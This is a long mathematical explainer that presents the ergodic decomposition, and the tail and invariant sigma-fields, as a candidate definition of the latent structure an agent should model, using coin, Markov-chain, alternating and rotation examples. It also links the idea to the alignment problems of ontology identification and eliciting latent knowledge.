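# Ergodic decomposition as a definition of the objective latent structure an agent should model

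## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The ergodic decomposition is a result in probability theory that splits a random process into simpler processes, each with fixed long-run statistics, so that any single run follows just one of them from start to finish. It comes from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that evolve under a fixed rule. Statisticians and economists use it to model learning.

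The proposal also suggests an answer to the older and vaguer question of which hidden things, if any, are really there behind an agent's observations. An agent usually predicts its observations by supposing something hidden behind them, such as a disease behind the symptoms or a bias behind the coin flips, and different agents can suppose different things while predicting equally well. Under the proposal, the real hidden structure consists of the information that never disappears from the observations, however long they go on.

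### One coin, three descriptions

The economists Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997), in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, start from a coin that somebody picks at random and then flips forever. Its bias θ, the probability of heads, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the observer never learns which coin it was. All the observer's predictions follow from one formula, which Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2013), in *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition*, write out: a particular run of k flips containing d heads has probability

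1 / ((k + 1) · C(k, d)),

where C(k, d) is the number of orders in which d heads can fall among k flips. Heads-heads-tails, for instance, has probability 1/(4 · 3) = 1/12, and so does tails-heads-heads.

In the story, nature draws a bias θ and then flips a coin with that bias, so the run has probability θ^d (1 − θ)^(k−d). Averaging this over all θ from 0 to 1 gives back the formula. The same coin can also be described by the formula alone, as a single law with no hidden stage. At the other extreme, we can suppose that nature draws an entire infinite sequence of heads and tails in advance and reveals it one flip at a time, so that nothing random remains after the first draw.

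These descriptions give the same probability to every event, so no amount of flipping could favour one over another. We can make infinitely many more by choosing a number c between 0 and 1 and sorting the coins into those with bias below c and those with bias above it. Each c gives a different description with two hidden possibilities.

Most people feel that the biases are the right description and the others are tricks, but it is harder to say why. How the coin was made can't be the reason, because the observer sees only flips, and a machine reading from an infinite pre-printed tape would look identical. Jackson and colleagues look for the answer in forecasting and set two requirements for a description.

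The decomposition should be fine enough to capture everything lasting, which the undivided law does not do. Before any flips, it gives heads a probability of 1/2 on flip one million. After 80 heads in the first 100 flips, that probability rises to 81/102, or about 0.79. The same is true of any later flip, however distant, so the undivided law leaves out something permanent. Someone who already knew the coin's bias, θ, would not have changed their forecast. Jackson and colleagues say that a component "follows a pattern" when early evidence does not change its forecasts of the distant future.

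It should also be coarse enough for an observer to learn. Infinite sequences fail this requirement, because someone told the sequence knows the next flip for certain, while an observer who has watched a million flips is still guessing. With biases, the observer's predictions approach those of someone told the bias. After n flips with d heads, the formula implies a probability of (d + 1)/(n + 2) for heads on the next flip. If θ is 0.8 and 80% of the flips are heads, that probability is 0.75 after ten flips and 0.799 after a thousand.

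Al-Najjar and Shmaya point out that an observer can "learn" a hidden quantity without getting better at prediction. Suppose the coin is known to be fair and the hidden quantity is the whole infinite sequence of flips. Each flip rules out all the sequences that disagree with it, so the observer's belief about the sequence converges on the truth in the standard technical sense. But the next flip remains exactly as uncertain as before. So it isn't enough for the observer's belief to converge on the true hidden variable; what the observer learns must also affect its predictions.

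### The vocabulary

To carry this beyond coins takes some terms from probability theory.

A *stochastic process* is a sequence of random quantities in time, such as the flips of a coin or the daily rainfall in a town. Its *law* is the assignment of a probability to every event about the whole history, including events like "heads comes up infinitely often" that no finite stretch of data could settle. A *decomposition* writes the law as a weighted mixture of other laws, the *components*:

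μ(A) = ∫ μ_θ(A) dλ(θ) for every event A.

Here μ is the law of the process, the μ_θ are its components, and λ, which a statistician would call a prior, gives their weights. The index θ is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain the observations. The difficulty is that each decomposition has its own latent variable. For the coin, it might be the bias, the complete sequence, or which side of c the bias lies on.

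The *shift* drops the first observation and moves the rest one place forward, so HTTH… becomes TTH…. A process is *stationary* if its probabilities stay the same whatever the starting time. The coin is stationary, so two heads in a row have probability 1/3 at flips 1,001 and 1,002, just as they do at flips 1 and 2. A child's height, measured every birthday, is not stationary, because the likely heights change as the child grows.

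A *sigma-field* is a collection of events closed under "not", "and" and countable "or". It can be thought of as the set of yes/no questions that some body of information can answer. Someone who knows the first two flips of a coin can answer "was the first one heads?" and "did they match?", but not "is the third one heads?" *Conditioning* on a sigma-field means replacing every probability with the one you would assign after learning the answers to all its questions, so the result depends on those answers. Conditional on the first two flips, for example, the chance of heads on the third is 3/4 after two heads, 1/2 after one head and one tail, and 1/4 after two tails.

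The shift doesn't change whether certain events occur. For example, dropping the first flip, or the first billion, doesn't affect whether the long-run fraction of heads is above 0.7. Such events make up the *invariant sigma-field*. The related *tail sigma-field* contains the events that one can decide using only the observations after any given time, however late. For the coin, both give the same information, which is the value of θ and nothing else. Roy and Schrittesser (2023) treat conditioning on either as equivalent for all *exchangeable* sequences, those in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. For other processes, the two can give different information.

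All such statements hold except on events of probability zero. A coin with bias 0.7 could land tails forever, and then its long-run fraction of heads would not be 0.7. De Castro and Al-Najjar (2008) note in *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability* that there are uncountably many sequences in which the fraction of heads never settles down. But an observer who regards the flips as exchangeable has to give these non-converging sequences a total probability of zero, and the theory ignores them.

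### The proposal

The proposal conditions the law of the process on the invariant sigma-field. This assigns a law to each possible history, the one an observer would use after learning the answer to every question whose answer does not change as the process runs. These laws are the components, and the latent variable an agent should model is which of them is in force. Loosely, the agent should model the information that the dynamics preserve indefinitely. A variant conditions on the tail sigma-field instead. In the coin example, both versions recover the coin's possible biases.

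Nearly everything in that paragraph is mathematics, apart from the word "should". The ergodic decomposition theorem guarantees that a stationary process has such components and that they do not split into different stationary ones. It gives no reason for an agent to care. The reason has to come from the argument about the coin: an agent that models less than this throws away information that would have improved its forecasts forever, and one that models more may be adding distinctions that no amount of observation would let it use. I̶t̶ 

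is a good argument for coins, and whether it holds for richer processes is much less obvious.

The proposal is relevant to two problems in AI alignment. One is *ontology identification*, the task of finding what in a system's world model corresponds to a concept that people care about. If hidden structure is the modeler's choice, an AI could match every human prediction using latent variables that resemble none of ours. The proposal would give the search a definite target by having the process being modeled determine the structure.

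*Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting a model to report what it knows, including what people could not check. In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, describes its approach as pointing to latent structure within a model. An objective account of latent structure would help specify what structure there is to point to.

### Where it comes from

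No single founding paper seems to exist. The proposal is an assembly of parts from people who were mostly working on other things.

The mathematics is the oldest part of the proposal. The statistician Cosma Shalizi traces versions of the decomposition theorem to John von Neumann's original work on ergodic theory. Shalizi's *On an Example of Vienneau's* (2010) treats Bruno de Finetti's theorem as a special case of the decomposition theorem. De Finetti's theorem generalizes the coin example to any infinite exchangeable sequence, which always behaves like independent draws from one fixed distribution that the observer does not know.

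De Finetti would have disliked the word "objective". For him probabilities were degrees of belief, and the unknown bias was a by-product of the symmetry in those beliefs. Schwarz (2025) reports in *De Finetti's Gambit* that this view is popular among some statisticians and philosophers but not widely accepted. It has also reached the alignment community through the LessWrong post *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*. People can therefore use the same theorem whether they think the hidden bias is a feature of the world or only of their beliefs.

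Economists proposed the criterion in the 1990s. Jackson and colleagues asked which of the infinitely many descriptions of a process is the "natural" one, partly because some results about learning in games change when the same situation is described differently. They showed that, for a certain class of processes, their two requirements single out the description obtained by conditioning on the tail sigma-field. Al-Najjar and Shmaya later studied the ergodic components of stationary processes, which in their words "capture our intuition of fundamentals of the process". In statistics, *Bayesian inference for stationary data on finite state spaces* (2017) similarly treats the ergodic laws as the appropriate parameter space for Bayesian work on stationary data.

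The alignment strand dates from about 2021 and is largely the work of John Wentworth. His standard example is a gas in a box. Any imprecision in measuring the molecules grows until it makes every large-scale forecast unreliable, except those of a few conserved quantities such as the energy. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that even a superintelligence would end up tracking the same few quantities as a human physicist, because its instruments also have finite precision.

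An earlier post, Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), identifies abstractions with the information that survives when one repeatedly discards a variable and redraws it given all the others. In Wentworth's *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), the gas illustrates "environment structure", where the dynamics themselves make some summaries useful to a huge range of agents. That post also describes a separate approach based on translation between agents. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents who agree on all predictions but may use different latent variables, and gives conditions that guarantee one agent's variables are a function of the other's.

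Wentworth mostly works with mutual information and resampling, and the economists were not thinking about AI. The proposal combines their work by taking "information that survives" to mean the invariant or tail sigma-field.

### What it has to get right

The coin is about as friendly an example as one could choose. For the proposal to work as a general definition of latent structure, it would have to pass at least these tests:

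- The structure has to exist. For stationary processes the decomposition theorem settles this, but few real streams of data are exactly stationary.
- It has to be unique, or the original problem comes straight back. Jackson and colleagues get uniqueness only up to an equivalence that ignores how components differ early on, which seems a fair price if lasting structure is what one is after.
- An observer has to be able to learn it, in the sense that shows up in predictions. Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove this for every stationary process with finitely many possible outcomes, with an exception for increasingly rare times.
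- It should not depend on who is looking. Two people with different priors over the coin's bias will disagree about the weights and can still agree on the list of components. Someone who doesn't think the flips are exchangeable may not accept even the list, and De Castro and Al-Najjar are explicit that judging experiments to be similar is subjective.
- It has to cover the concepts people actually use. This looks like the hardest test. Al-Najjar and Shmaya describe an economy with a hidden state, good or bad, that carries over from one period to the next with probability p and shows itself correctly in the data with probability q. If p and q are both unknown and less than 1, they are what survives indefinitely, and so they are what the proposal picks out. Whether the economy is in its bad state right now is information that fades, and the proposal leaves it out, although "recession" is just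 the sort of concept one would hope to find in a model of the economy.

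## How does the ergodic decomposition split a process into components?

Existence and uniqueness, the first two items on that list, are proven for stationary processes. The coin of unknown bias is too simple to show how this works, since the order of its flips carries no information, so we use a slightly richer example. Somebody connects a machine to one of two sources and then leaves it printing 0s and 1s forever. The source is a fair coin with probability 0.6 and a two-state *Markov chain* with probability 0.4. In a Markov chain, the chances for the next symbol depend only on the current one. This chain prints a 1 with probability 0.1 after a 0, and a 0 with probability 0.3 after a 1.

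The chain produces long runs of 0s. Over time, a fraction 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 of its symbols are 1s, because it must switch from 0 to 1 as often as it switches from 1 to 0. If we set its first symbol to 1 with probability 0.25, the chain is stationary, and so is the whole machine.

At any given time, the machine prints a 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. But in every run (outside a set with total probability zero), the long-run frequency of 1s is either 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the source. The ergodic decomposition is a general way to recover these two frequencies from the machine's overall probabilities, without knowing in advance that there are two sources.

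### Invariant events and long-run averages

Write x = x₁x₂x₃… for a history and T for the shift, so that Tx = x₂x₃x₄…. An event A is *invariant* if x belongs to A exactly when Tx does, or T⁻¹A = A. "The block 111 occurs somewhere" is not invariant, because dropping the first symbol might destroy the only occurrence, though "111 occurs infinitely often" is. (Every invariant event is also a tail event, but some tail events are not invariant.)

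A law μ is stationary if μ(T⁻¹A) = μ(A) for every event A. A stationary law is *ergodic* if μ(A) is 0 or 1 for every invariant event A. The fair coin and the chain are ergodic. The machine isn't, because the invariant event that 1s have frequency 0.25 has probability 0.4.

The main tool is a theorem that George Birkhoff proved in 1931. Let μ be stationary, and let f be any numerical function of the history with a finite expected value. Then for almost every history x,

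(1/n) · [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f | 𝓘](x) as n → ∞,

where 𝓘 is the invariant sigma-field and the right-hand side is the expected value of f conditional on it. If μ is ergodic, the limit is simply the constant E[f].

Let f be 1 when the history begins with a 1 and 0 otherwise. The average on the left is the fraction of 1s so far. For a coin of known bias, Birkhoff's theorem reduces to the ordinary law of large numbers. It does not require the observations to be independent, but the limit may vary from one history to another. For the machine, the limit is 0.25 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. Its expected value is 0.4, the machine's overall chance of a 1.

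### Reading a law off a single history

*The ergodic decomposition of stationary discrete random processes* (Gray and Davisson, 1974) proves a version of the decomposition theorem that starts from individual sequences. This approach is the easiest to follow when there are finitely many symbols.

Take one history and pick a finite block of symbols, such as 11. Slide along the history and record the fraction of positions at which the block occurs. By Birkhoff's theorem, this fraction converges for almost every history. There are only countably many finite blocks, and countably many sets of probability zero still have total probability zero, so for almost every history the frequencies of all the blocks converge together. For the machine, the first few are:

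| Block | Frequency if the source is the chain | Frequency if the source is the coin | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 00 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 01 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

We need the longer blocks because some sources have the same single-symbol frequencies. A chain that switches with probability 0.3 from either state prints 1s half the time, like the coin, but the block 11 has frequency 0.35 for the chain and 0.25 for the coin.

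These frequencies determine a probability law. Every 1 begins either a 10 or an 11, so the frequencies of those two blocks add up to the frequency of 1 (for the chain, 0.075 + 0.175 = 0.25). The same consistency holds for blocks of every length, so by Kolmogorov's extension theorem exactly one law on infinite histories, μ_x, has these frequencies as its block probabilities. It is stationary because every 1 after the first symbol also ends either a 01 or an 11, so summing over the symbol before a block gives the same result as summing over the symbol after it. This is also why 01 and 10 have the same frequency in the table, since a string can't switch from 0 to 1 twice without switching back in between.

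To show that μ_x is ergodic, we also use the law μ that produced x. Birkhoff's limit is a conditional expectation, so μ_x is μ conditioned on the invariant sigma-field. The block frequencies are invariant and there are countably many of them, so conditioning fixes them all at once. Therefore, under μ_x, almost every history has the same block frequencies as x.

Now apply Birkhoff's theorem a second time, to μ_x. The frequency of a block w is constant under this law, so learning whether an invariant event A occurred can't change the probability that the history begins with w:

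μ_x(A and w) = μ_x(A) · μ_x(w).

This extends from blocks to all events, because we can approximate any event by combinations of blocks. We can therefore replace w with A itself, which gives μ_x(A) = μ_x(A)², so μ_x(A) is either 0 or 1.

The argument works for almost every history, meaning that every stationary law gives the exceptions a total probability of zero. One exception is the string 0 1 00 11 000 111…, whose runs keep getting longer. All its block frequencies exist, but they describe a non-ergodic law that produces all 0s with probability 1/2 and all 1s with probability 1/2. Shalizi's lecture chapter *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* states the result for every history whose block frequencies exist, which is slightly too strong.

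The last step is to average over histories:

μ(B) = ∫ μ_x(B) dμ(x) for every event B.

For the machine, μ_x is the law of the chain with probability 0.4 and the law of the coin with probability 0.6, so the decomposition recovers the two sources and their weights.

### The theorem

The ergodic decomposition theorem states that every stationary law is a mixture of ergodic laws, μ = ∫ ν dΠ(ν), with a unique weighting Π. It holds for observations that are symbols from a finite set, real numbers, or practically anything else. *A backward ergodic theorem along trees and its consequences for free group actions* (2020) credits Farrell and Varadarajan, who published in 1962 and 1963, with showing that the decomposition exists. The paper defines a decomposition as a map from histories to ergodic laws, and any two such maps agree on almost every history.

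The same frequencies show that the decomposition is unique. In any mixture of ergodic laws for the machine, a history drawn from one component almost surely has that component's block frequencies. The mixture's weights must therefore match the distribution of block frequencies under μ, so only one mixture is possible.

The decomposition also applies to some processes that are not stationary. Suppose the chain always starts with a 1. The chance of a 1 is then 1 at the first step, 0.7 at the second and 0.52 at the third, and it falls towards 0.25. This process is not stationary, but its probabilities converge when we average them over time. The theorem in *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* covers all such "asymptotically mean stationary" processes. It splits the time-averaged law, which does not depend on the starting symbol.

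A component can be much more complex than the bias of a coin. Two numbers specify a two-state Markov chain, but an ergodic law can depend on arbitrarily long stretches of the past, and then a finite list of parameters may not be enough to specify it. *Bayesian inference for stationary data on finite state spaces* attributes the lack of general-purpose Bayesian models for stationary data to this richness. If an agent followed the proposal literally, its latent variable would be an infinite table of block frequencies.

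### Ergodic laws as corners

The ergodic laws also have a geometric description. A mixture of two stationary laws is stationary, so the stationary laws form a *convex set*, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The *extreme points* of such a set are the points that don't lie strictly between two others, like the corners of a triangle. The ergodic laws are exactly the extreme points of the set of stationary laws.

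If μ is not ergodic, some invariant event A has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Conditioning on A gives one stationary law, conditioning on its complement gives another, and μ is a mixture of the two. For the machine, A could be "1s have frequency 0.25", and the two laws are then the chain and the coin. Conversely, an ergodic μ cannot be a mixture of two different stationary laws with positive weight on each. Any event with probability 1 under such a mixture has probability 1 under both laws. If μ is ergodic, one such event is that a history has μ's block frequencies, so both laws have the same block probabilities as μ and are equal to it.

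A point in a shape can sometimes be written as a mixture of the corners in more than one way. The centre of a square, for example, is halfway between either pair of opposite corners. In a triangle, each point has only one set of weights on the corners. Because Π is unique, the stationary laws behave like an infinite-dimensional triangle, called a simplex.

But which points are corners depends on the set we start with. If we start with all laws on infinite sequences, the corners are the laws that put probability 1 on a single sequence. The decomposition into these corners is also unique, and it describes the coin as a tape printed in advance. Requiring every component to be stationary excludes this description, since a single sequence has a stationary law only if it repeats one symbol forever. Sorting coins by whether their bias is above or below c does give stationary components, but they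 aren't corners, because each still mixes many biases. So the theorem removes the ambiguity only if we first require the components to look the same from every starting time. That seems a reasonable requirement for lasting structure, but the theorem assumes it and doesn't prove it.

### De Finetti's theorem as a special case

De Finetti's theorem is the ergodic decomposition applied to infinite exchangeable sequences, whose probabilities don't depend on the order of the observations. Such a sequence is stationary, so the decomposition applies, and its components are also exchangeable. Suppose ν is one of these components. By exchangeability, the probability of a 1 at both of the first two positions equals the probability of a 1 at positions 1 and n, for any n > 1. If we average over many values of n, the indicator of a 1 at position n is replaced by the long-run frequency of 1s, which is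 the constant ν(1) because ν is ergodic. The probability of two 1s is therefore ν(1) · ν(1). The same argument for longer blocks shows that the observations under ν are independent draws from one distribution.

De Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to the machine, because exchangeability would require 001 and 010 to be equally probable, and the machine gives them probabilities of 0.102 and 0.084. Economic data usually aren't exchangeable either, so *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes*, a chapter of an online book, assumes stationarity instead. The machine does have a weaker symmetry. Both of its sources are Markov chains (the coin is a chain that switches with probability 0.5), so the probability of a string depends only on its first symbol and on how many times each symbol is followed by a 0 or a 1. Freedman proved in 1962 that stationary laws with this symmetry are mixtures of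 Markov chains.

Statisticians have derived other familiar models in the same way. Lauritzen's *Examples of extreme point models in statistics* (1980) fixes both a running total to summarize the data and the probabilities of the data given that total. The extreme points of the resulting set of laws are the exponential families and their limits. Exponential families include the normal and Poisson distributions.

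### The component as a summary of the data

Eugene Dynkin interpreted the decomposition statistically in 1978. A *sufficient statistic* for a family of laws is a summary of the data such that the conditional distribution of the data given the summary is the same under every law in the family. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if we can compute it from any other sufficient statistic.

We computed μ_x from the history alone, so all observers who start with a stationary law arrive at the same μ_x after conditioning on the component. Suppose one observer of the machine gives probability 0.6 to the source being the coin, and a second gives it 0.9. The first then predicts a 1 as the next symbol with probability 0.4, and the second with probability 0.475. If both learn that the source is the chain, they agree. They would still disagree if they learned only a coarser summary that lumped the chain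 and the coin together, so the component is minimal as well as sufficient for the family of all stationary laws.

The data are still useful for forecasting once the component is known. If the source is the chain, the latest symbol helps predict the next one, which is 1 with probability 0.7 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0. The component does not specify the chain's current state, just as it did not specify whether the economy was in recession.

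### A flaw in a common proof

*Self-conditionally trivial sub-sigma-algebras* (Newman, 2023) quotes a shorter but incorrect argument that the components are ergodic. According to this argument, once we condition on all the invariant events, each of them has either happened or not, so its conditional probability is 1 or 0, and a law that gives every invariant event probability 1 or 0 is ergodic by definition.

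For any single invariant event, the conditional probability is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, except on a set of histories with probability zero. But there are uncountably many invariant events, each with its own exceptional set, and together those sets can cover every history. In Newman's example, a number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the available questions are "is it exactly c?", one for each c. The answer to each question is no with probability 1, so conditioning on any finite number of them, or on all of them, leaves the law uniform. Yet the answer is yes when c is the number drawn, and the conditional law gives that answer probability zero.

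The fair coin has the same problem. Take a history x, and let A be the set of all histories that match x once we delete some finite opening stretch from each. This set is invariant and contains x, but it has only countably many members, so the fair coin gives it probability zero. For every x, the conditional law is therefore wrong about an invariant event that occurred. *Improper regular conditional distributions* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2001) showed that conditioning on tail events or on symmetric events (those unaffected by reordering finitely many observations) can fail in this way to the greatest possible extent.

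In these examples the conditional law still gives events in the sigma-field probabilities of 0 or 1, even if it sometimes gives the wrong one. In general it can also give them probabilities in between, so conditioning on a sigma-field need not make that sigma-field trivial. Berti and Rigo (2007), in *0-1 laws for regular conditional distributions*, draw two independent numbers from a normal distribution and condition on the sigma-field generated by the first number and all events of probability zero. The conditional law fixes the first number and leaves the second one normal. The event that the first number has exactly this value and the second is positive or zero has overall probability zero, so it belongs to the sigma-field, but its conditional probability is 1/2.

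Conditioning on a sigma-field makes it trivial, meaning that each of its events has probability zero or one, whenever countably many events generate it, apart from a set of probability zero. The invariant sigma-field usually fails this test, but the theorem still holds because countably many block frequencies determine the component. Berti and Rigo prove that tail sigma-fields always become trivial under conditioning, and a companion paper, *A conditional 0-1 law for the symmetric sigma-field* (Berti and Rigo, 2007), proves the same for symmetric events. *A note on the "conditional triviality" property for regular conditional distributions* (Newman, 2015) considers conditioning twice and shows that the sigma-field becomes trivial exactly when the result of the second conditioning can vary measurably with the outcomes of both.

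Conditioning on the invariant sigma-field gives less information than learning the answer to every question whose answer never changes because, as Newman shows, we can construct it as a limit of what we would learn from finitely many questions. Somebody with all the answers would know which set A the history belonged to, and so would know the entire history except for a finite opening stretch and where to start reading. If conditioning gave that much information, the component of a fair coin would be close to a tape printed in advance instead of a fair coin.

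### How little structure the theorem needs

The construction above used time averages, but other proofs do without them. In *A category-theoretic proof of the ergodic decomposition theorem*, Moss and Perrone (2022) use an axiomatic form of probability whose basic notion is a random transition from one space to another. They assume only that conditional distributions exist and that there is an object which records the invariant information and nothing else. Their proof maps each history to its invariant information, then returns to the space of histories by conditioning on that information. Extracting the invariant information again gives the same result, so it is not random within a component.

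This proof doesn't depend on time or on taking limits, so we can replace the shift with any collection of transformations that includes "do nothing" and the result of performing any two in sequence. If we use reorderings of finitely many observations, the observations within each component are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as in de Finetti's theorem. This generality is awkward for the proposal, because different collections can leave different information invariant, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another. The shift is the obvious candidate for an agent that receives its observations in order, but the argument for it has to come from the agent's situation.

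*Categorical probability spaces, ergodic decompositions, and transitions to equilibrium* (Ensarguet and Perrone, 2023) extends the result to random transformations and proves uniqueness. It also shows that a process has the same invariant information when it runs backwards. These results hold "almost surely" in a sense that allows the set of exceptional histories to differ from one event to the next. Newman's examples show that this is weaker than having a single exceptional set for all invariant events. For sequences under the ordinary shift, the argument from block frequencies gives the stronger version.

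## What does the tail sigma-field keep that the invariant one loses?

An invariant event is unchanged when we drop the first observation and renumber the rest. A tail event only has to remain decidable after we drop any finite number of observations, and the rest keep their original numbers. This difference doesn't matter for coin flips, but for a periodic process it determines whether the phase (where the process is in its cycle at a given time) counts as structure.

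Write 𝓕ₙ for the questions that the observations xₙ, xₙ₊₁, xₙ₊₂, … can answer. This sigma-field shrinks as n grows, because there are fewer observations to go on. The tail sigma-field 𝓣 consists of the events that belong to all of them:

𝓣 = 𝓕₁ ∩ 𝓕₂ ∩ 𝓕₃ ∩ …

Every invariant event A is a tail event. If T⁻¹A = A, then T⁻ⁿA = A for every n, so a history belongs to A exactly when the part of it after time n does. The observations after any given time therefore determine whether A occurred.

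This proof works only if the history has a beginning. If the observations also run back forever, "a 1 occurs somewhere" is invariant but not a tail event, because changing a single symbol can make it false. *On generalized Namioka spaces and joint continuity of functions* (2026) notes that an invariant event need not be a tail event when a group indexes the observations, as the integers do here. In a stationary process these exceptions don't matter, because a symbol that occurs at all almost surely occurs infinitely often.

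### A source that keeps time

We need dependent observations to find a tail event that isn't invariant. By *Kolmogorov's zero-one law*, every tail event has probability 0 or 1 if the observations are independent. For every n, a tail event A depends only on what happens after time n, so it is independent of the first n observations. A is therefore independent of every event determined by finitely many observations. These events approximate all others, including A, so A is independent of itself. Its probability then equals its own square, as in the proof that the components are ergodic, so it must be 0 or 1. The proof doesn't require the observations to have the same distribution.

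Now suppose a source has two phases. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in the high phase and 0.1 in the low phase. It starts in either phase with equal probability and changes phase after every symbol. The source is stationary because it is equally likely to be in either phase at any time.

The source is also ergodic. Suppose A is an invariant event. Once we fix the starting phase, the symbols are independent, so A has probability 0 or 1 by Kolmogorov's zero-one law. Dropping the first symbol of a run that starts high gives a run that starts low. This doesn't change whether A occurs, so A has the same probability for both starting phases, and its overall probability is 0 or 1. The ergodic decomposition therefore has only one component, the source itself.

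But the event that 1s make up 90% of the odd-numbered symbols has probability 1/2, and it is in the tail sigma-field because we can decide it from the symbols after any time, as long as we know which of them have odd numbers. The shift swaps odd and even numbers, so the event is not invariant. The tail contains one bit of information, the starting phase, and by Kolmogorov's zero-one law it contains nothing else.

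That bit is useful. Before any data, the chance of a 1 at symbol 1,000,001 is 0.5. If the first symbol is a 1, the source started high with probability 0.9, and the forecast rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each further symbol multiplies or divides the odds of a high start by 9. After ten symbols, nine of which fit a high start, those odds are about 43 million to one. So the observer learns the phase almost immediately and can use it in every later forecast, yet the invariant sigma-field omits it. The ergodic component fails Jackson and colleagues' test for following a pattern, just as the undivided law of the coin did.

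However, this effect requires perfectly regular switching. The source is the economy from the first section with p = 0 and q = 0.9, so the hidden state switches at every step. If we set p to 0.01, the source fails to switch about once in a hundred steps. Knowing the starting phase then shifts the forecast by 2% less with each step. After 100 steps 13% of the original advantage is left, and in the limit none is, so the tail contains nothing. Results in Bradley (2005), *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, imply that an ergodic Markov chain with finitely many states leaves something in the tail only if it is periodic. By this standard, a seasonal cycle no longer counts as lasting structure if it occasionally slips by a day.

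### What mixing means for forecasts

A law ν is *mixing*, as we use the word here, if every tail event has probability 0 or 1. An equivalent condition is that for every event B,

sup |ν(A and B) − ν(A) · ν(B)| → 0 as n → ∞,

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all events A in 𝓕ₙ. In other words, early evidence eventually stops affecting forecasts of the far future, and it does so for all far-future events together.

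We can show that a trivial tail implies this by predicting B backwards from the observations after time n. As n grows, the information in 𝓕ₙ shrinks to that in 𝓣, and by a standard convergence theorem the probability of B given 𝓕ₙ approaches its probability given 𝓣. If all tail events have probability 0 or 1, this limit is ν(B). The supremum is at most the average distance between the probability of B given 𝓕ₙ and ν(B), so it also goes to zero.

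The two-state chain from the previous section is mixing. If it starts with a 1, the chance of a 1 after n steps exceeds the long-run value of 0.25 by 0.75 × 0.6ⁿ, which is below 0.00003 after twenty steps.

Ergodic theorists usually use "mixing" in a weaker sense, which requires the difference above to vanish for each fixed pair of events as one of them moves later, but not at the same rate for all pairs. Bradley notes that a trivial tail implies this weaker property, which in turn implies ergodicity. The alternating source lacks even the weaker property. The chance that two symbols n steps apart are both 1 is 0.41 when n is even and 0.09 when n is odd, so it never settles at 0.25, as mixing would require.

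### Conditioning on the tail

Conditioning on the tail splits the alternating source into two components. The probability of a 1 is 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … in one and 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, … in the other. Neither component is stationary, because its distribution depends on the starting time. We have therefore given up the stationarity requirement that made the decomposition in the previous section unique.

In return, if we condition any law, stationary or not, on its tail, almost every component is mixing (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, Proposition 5.1). The economists preferred the tail for this reason, since someone who knows the component can then make forecasts of the distant future that early data won't change.

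Jackson and colleagues had already stated this result, but their proof assumed that the conditioned law gives every tail event probability 0 or 1. This needs proof, and as we saw, the easy proof fails for the tail of a sequence of coin flips. Al-Najjar and Shmaya point out the gap and fill it with Berti and Rigo's theorem on tail sigma-fields.

Because countably many events generate each 𝓕ₙ, even though no countable collection generates the tail itself, Berti and Rigo don't have to check the tail events one at a time. They only need to prove the limit in the last subsection for a countable list of events B and, for each n, a countable list of events A. The backwards-prediction argument, applied conditionally on 𝓣, proves the limit for each B except on a set of histories with probability zero. Because the list of events B is countable, the limit holds for the whole list at almost every history,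 so the component is mixing.

### A source that forgets nothing

In the alternating source, one bit persists and the rest is noise. At the other extreme is a source in which everything persists. A point starts at a uniformly random position on a circle of circumference 1 and moves around it by a fixed irrational distance α at every step. The source prints a 1 when the point is in the first half of the circle and a 0 when it is in the second half. Only the starting point is random.

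The source is ergodic. An invariant event corresponds to a set of starting points that stays the same when we rotate the circle by α, and therefore also by 2α, 3α and so on. Because α is irrational, these rotations come arbitrarily close to every rotation. Only a set of length 0 or 1 stays the same under all of them.

Yet the tail contains the whole history. If two points start at different places on the circle, the distance between them never changes as they rotate, and they visit every part of the circle again and again, so they are in different halves infinitely often and produce different symbols each time. The symbols after any time n therefore determine where the point was at time n, and rotating it back by nα gives its starting point. Each component of the tail decomposition therefore assigns probability 1 to a single sequence.

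For a coin, the same description was the tape printed in advance, which we rejected because the observer could never learn to use it, but here the observer can. The possible strings of n symbols divide the circle into 2n arcs, one for each string, and the next symbol is uncertain in at most two of them. After a thousand symbols, the observer knows the starting point to within an arc of average length 0.0005. Astronomers similarly predict eclipses centuries ahead from the present positions of the Sun and Moon.

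We can also add noise to the rotation. Suppose the source prints a 1 with probability 0.9 when the point is in the first half of the circle and 0.1 when it is in the second. The tail still determines the starting point, because we can follow any candidate around the circle and check how often a 1 appears while the candidate is in the first half. Only the true starting point gives a frequency of 0.9. Given the starting point, the symbols are independent, so by Kolmogorov's zero-one law the tail contains no information about the noise.

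| Source | Information in the invariant sigma-field | Information in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Coin of known bias | None | None |
| Coin of unknown bias | The bias | The bias |
| Alternating source | None | The starting phase |
| Rotation with noise | None | The starting point |
| Rotation without noise | None | The starting point, and so the whole history |

The tail decomposition summarizes a process well when the process combines periodic behavior with noise, because it separates the two. It doesn't summarize a purely periodic system at all. If an agent's world consisted of a thousand perfect clocks, the decomposition would include the position of every hand.

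### Why the direction of time usually doesn't matter

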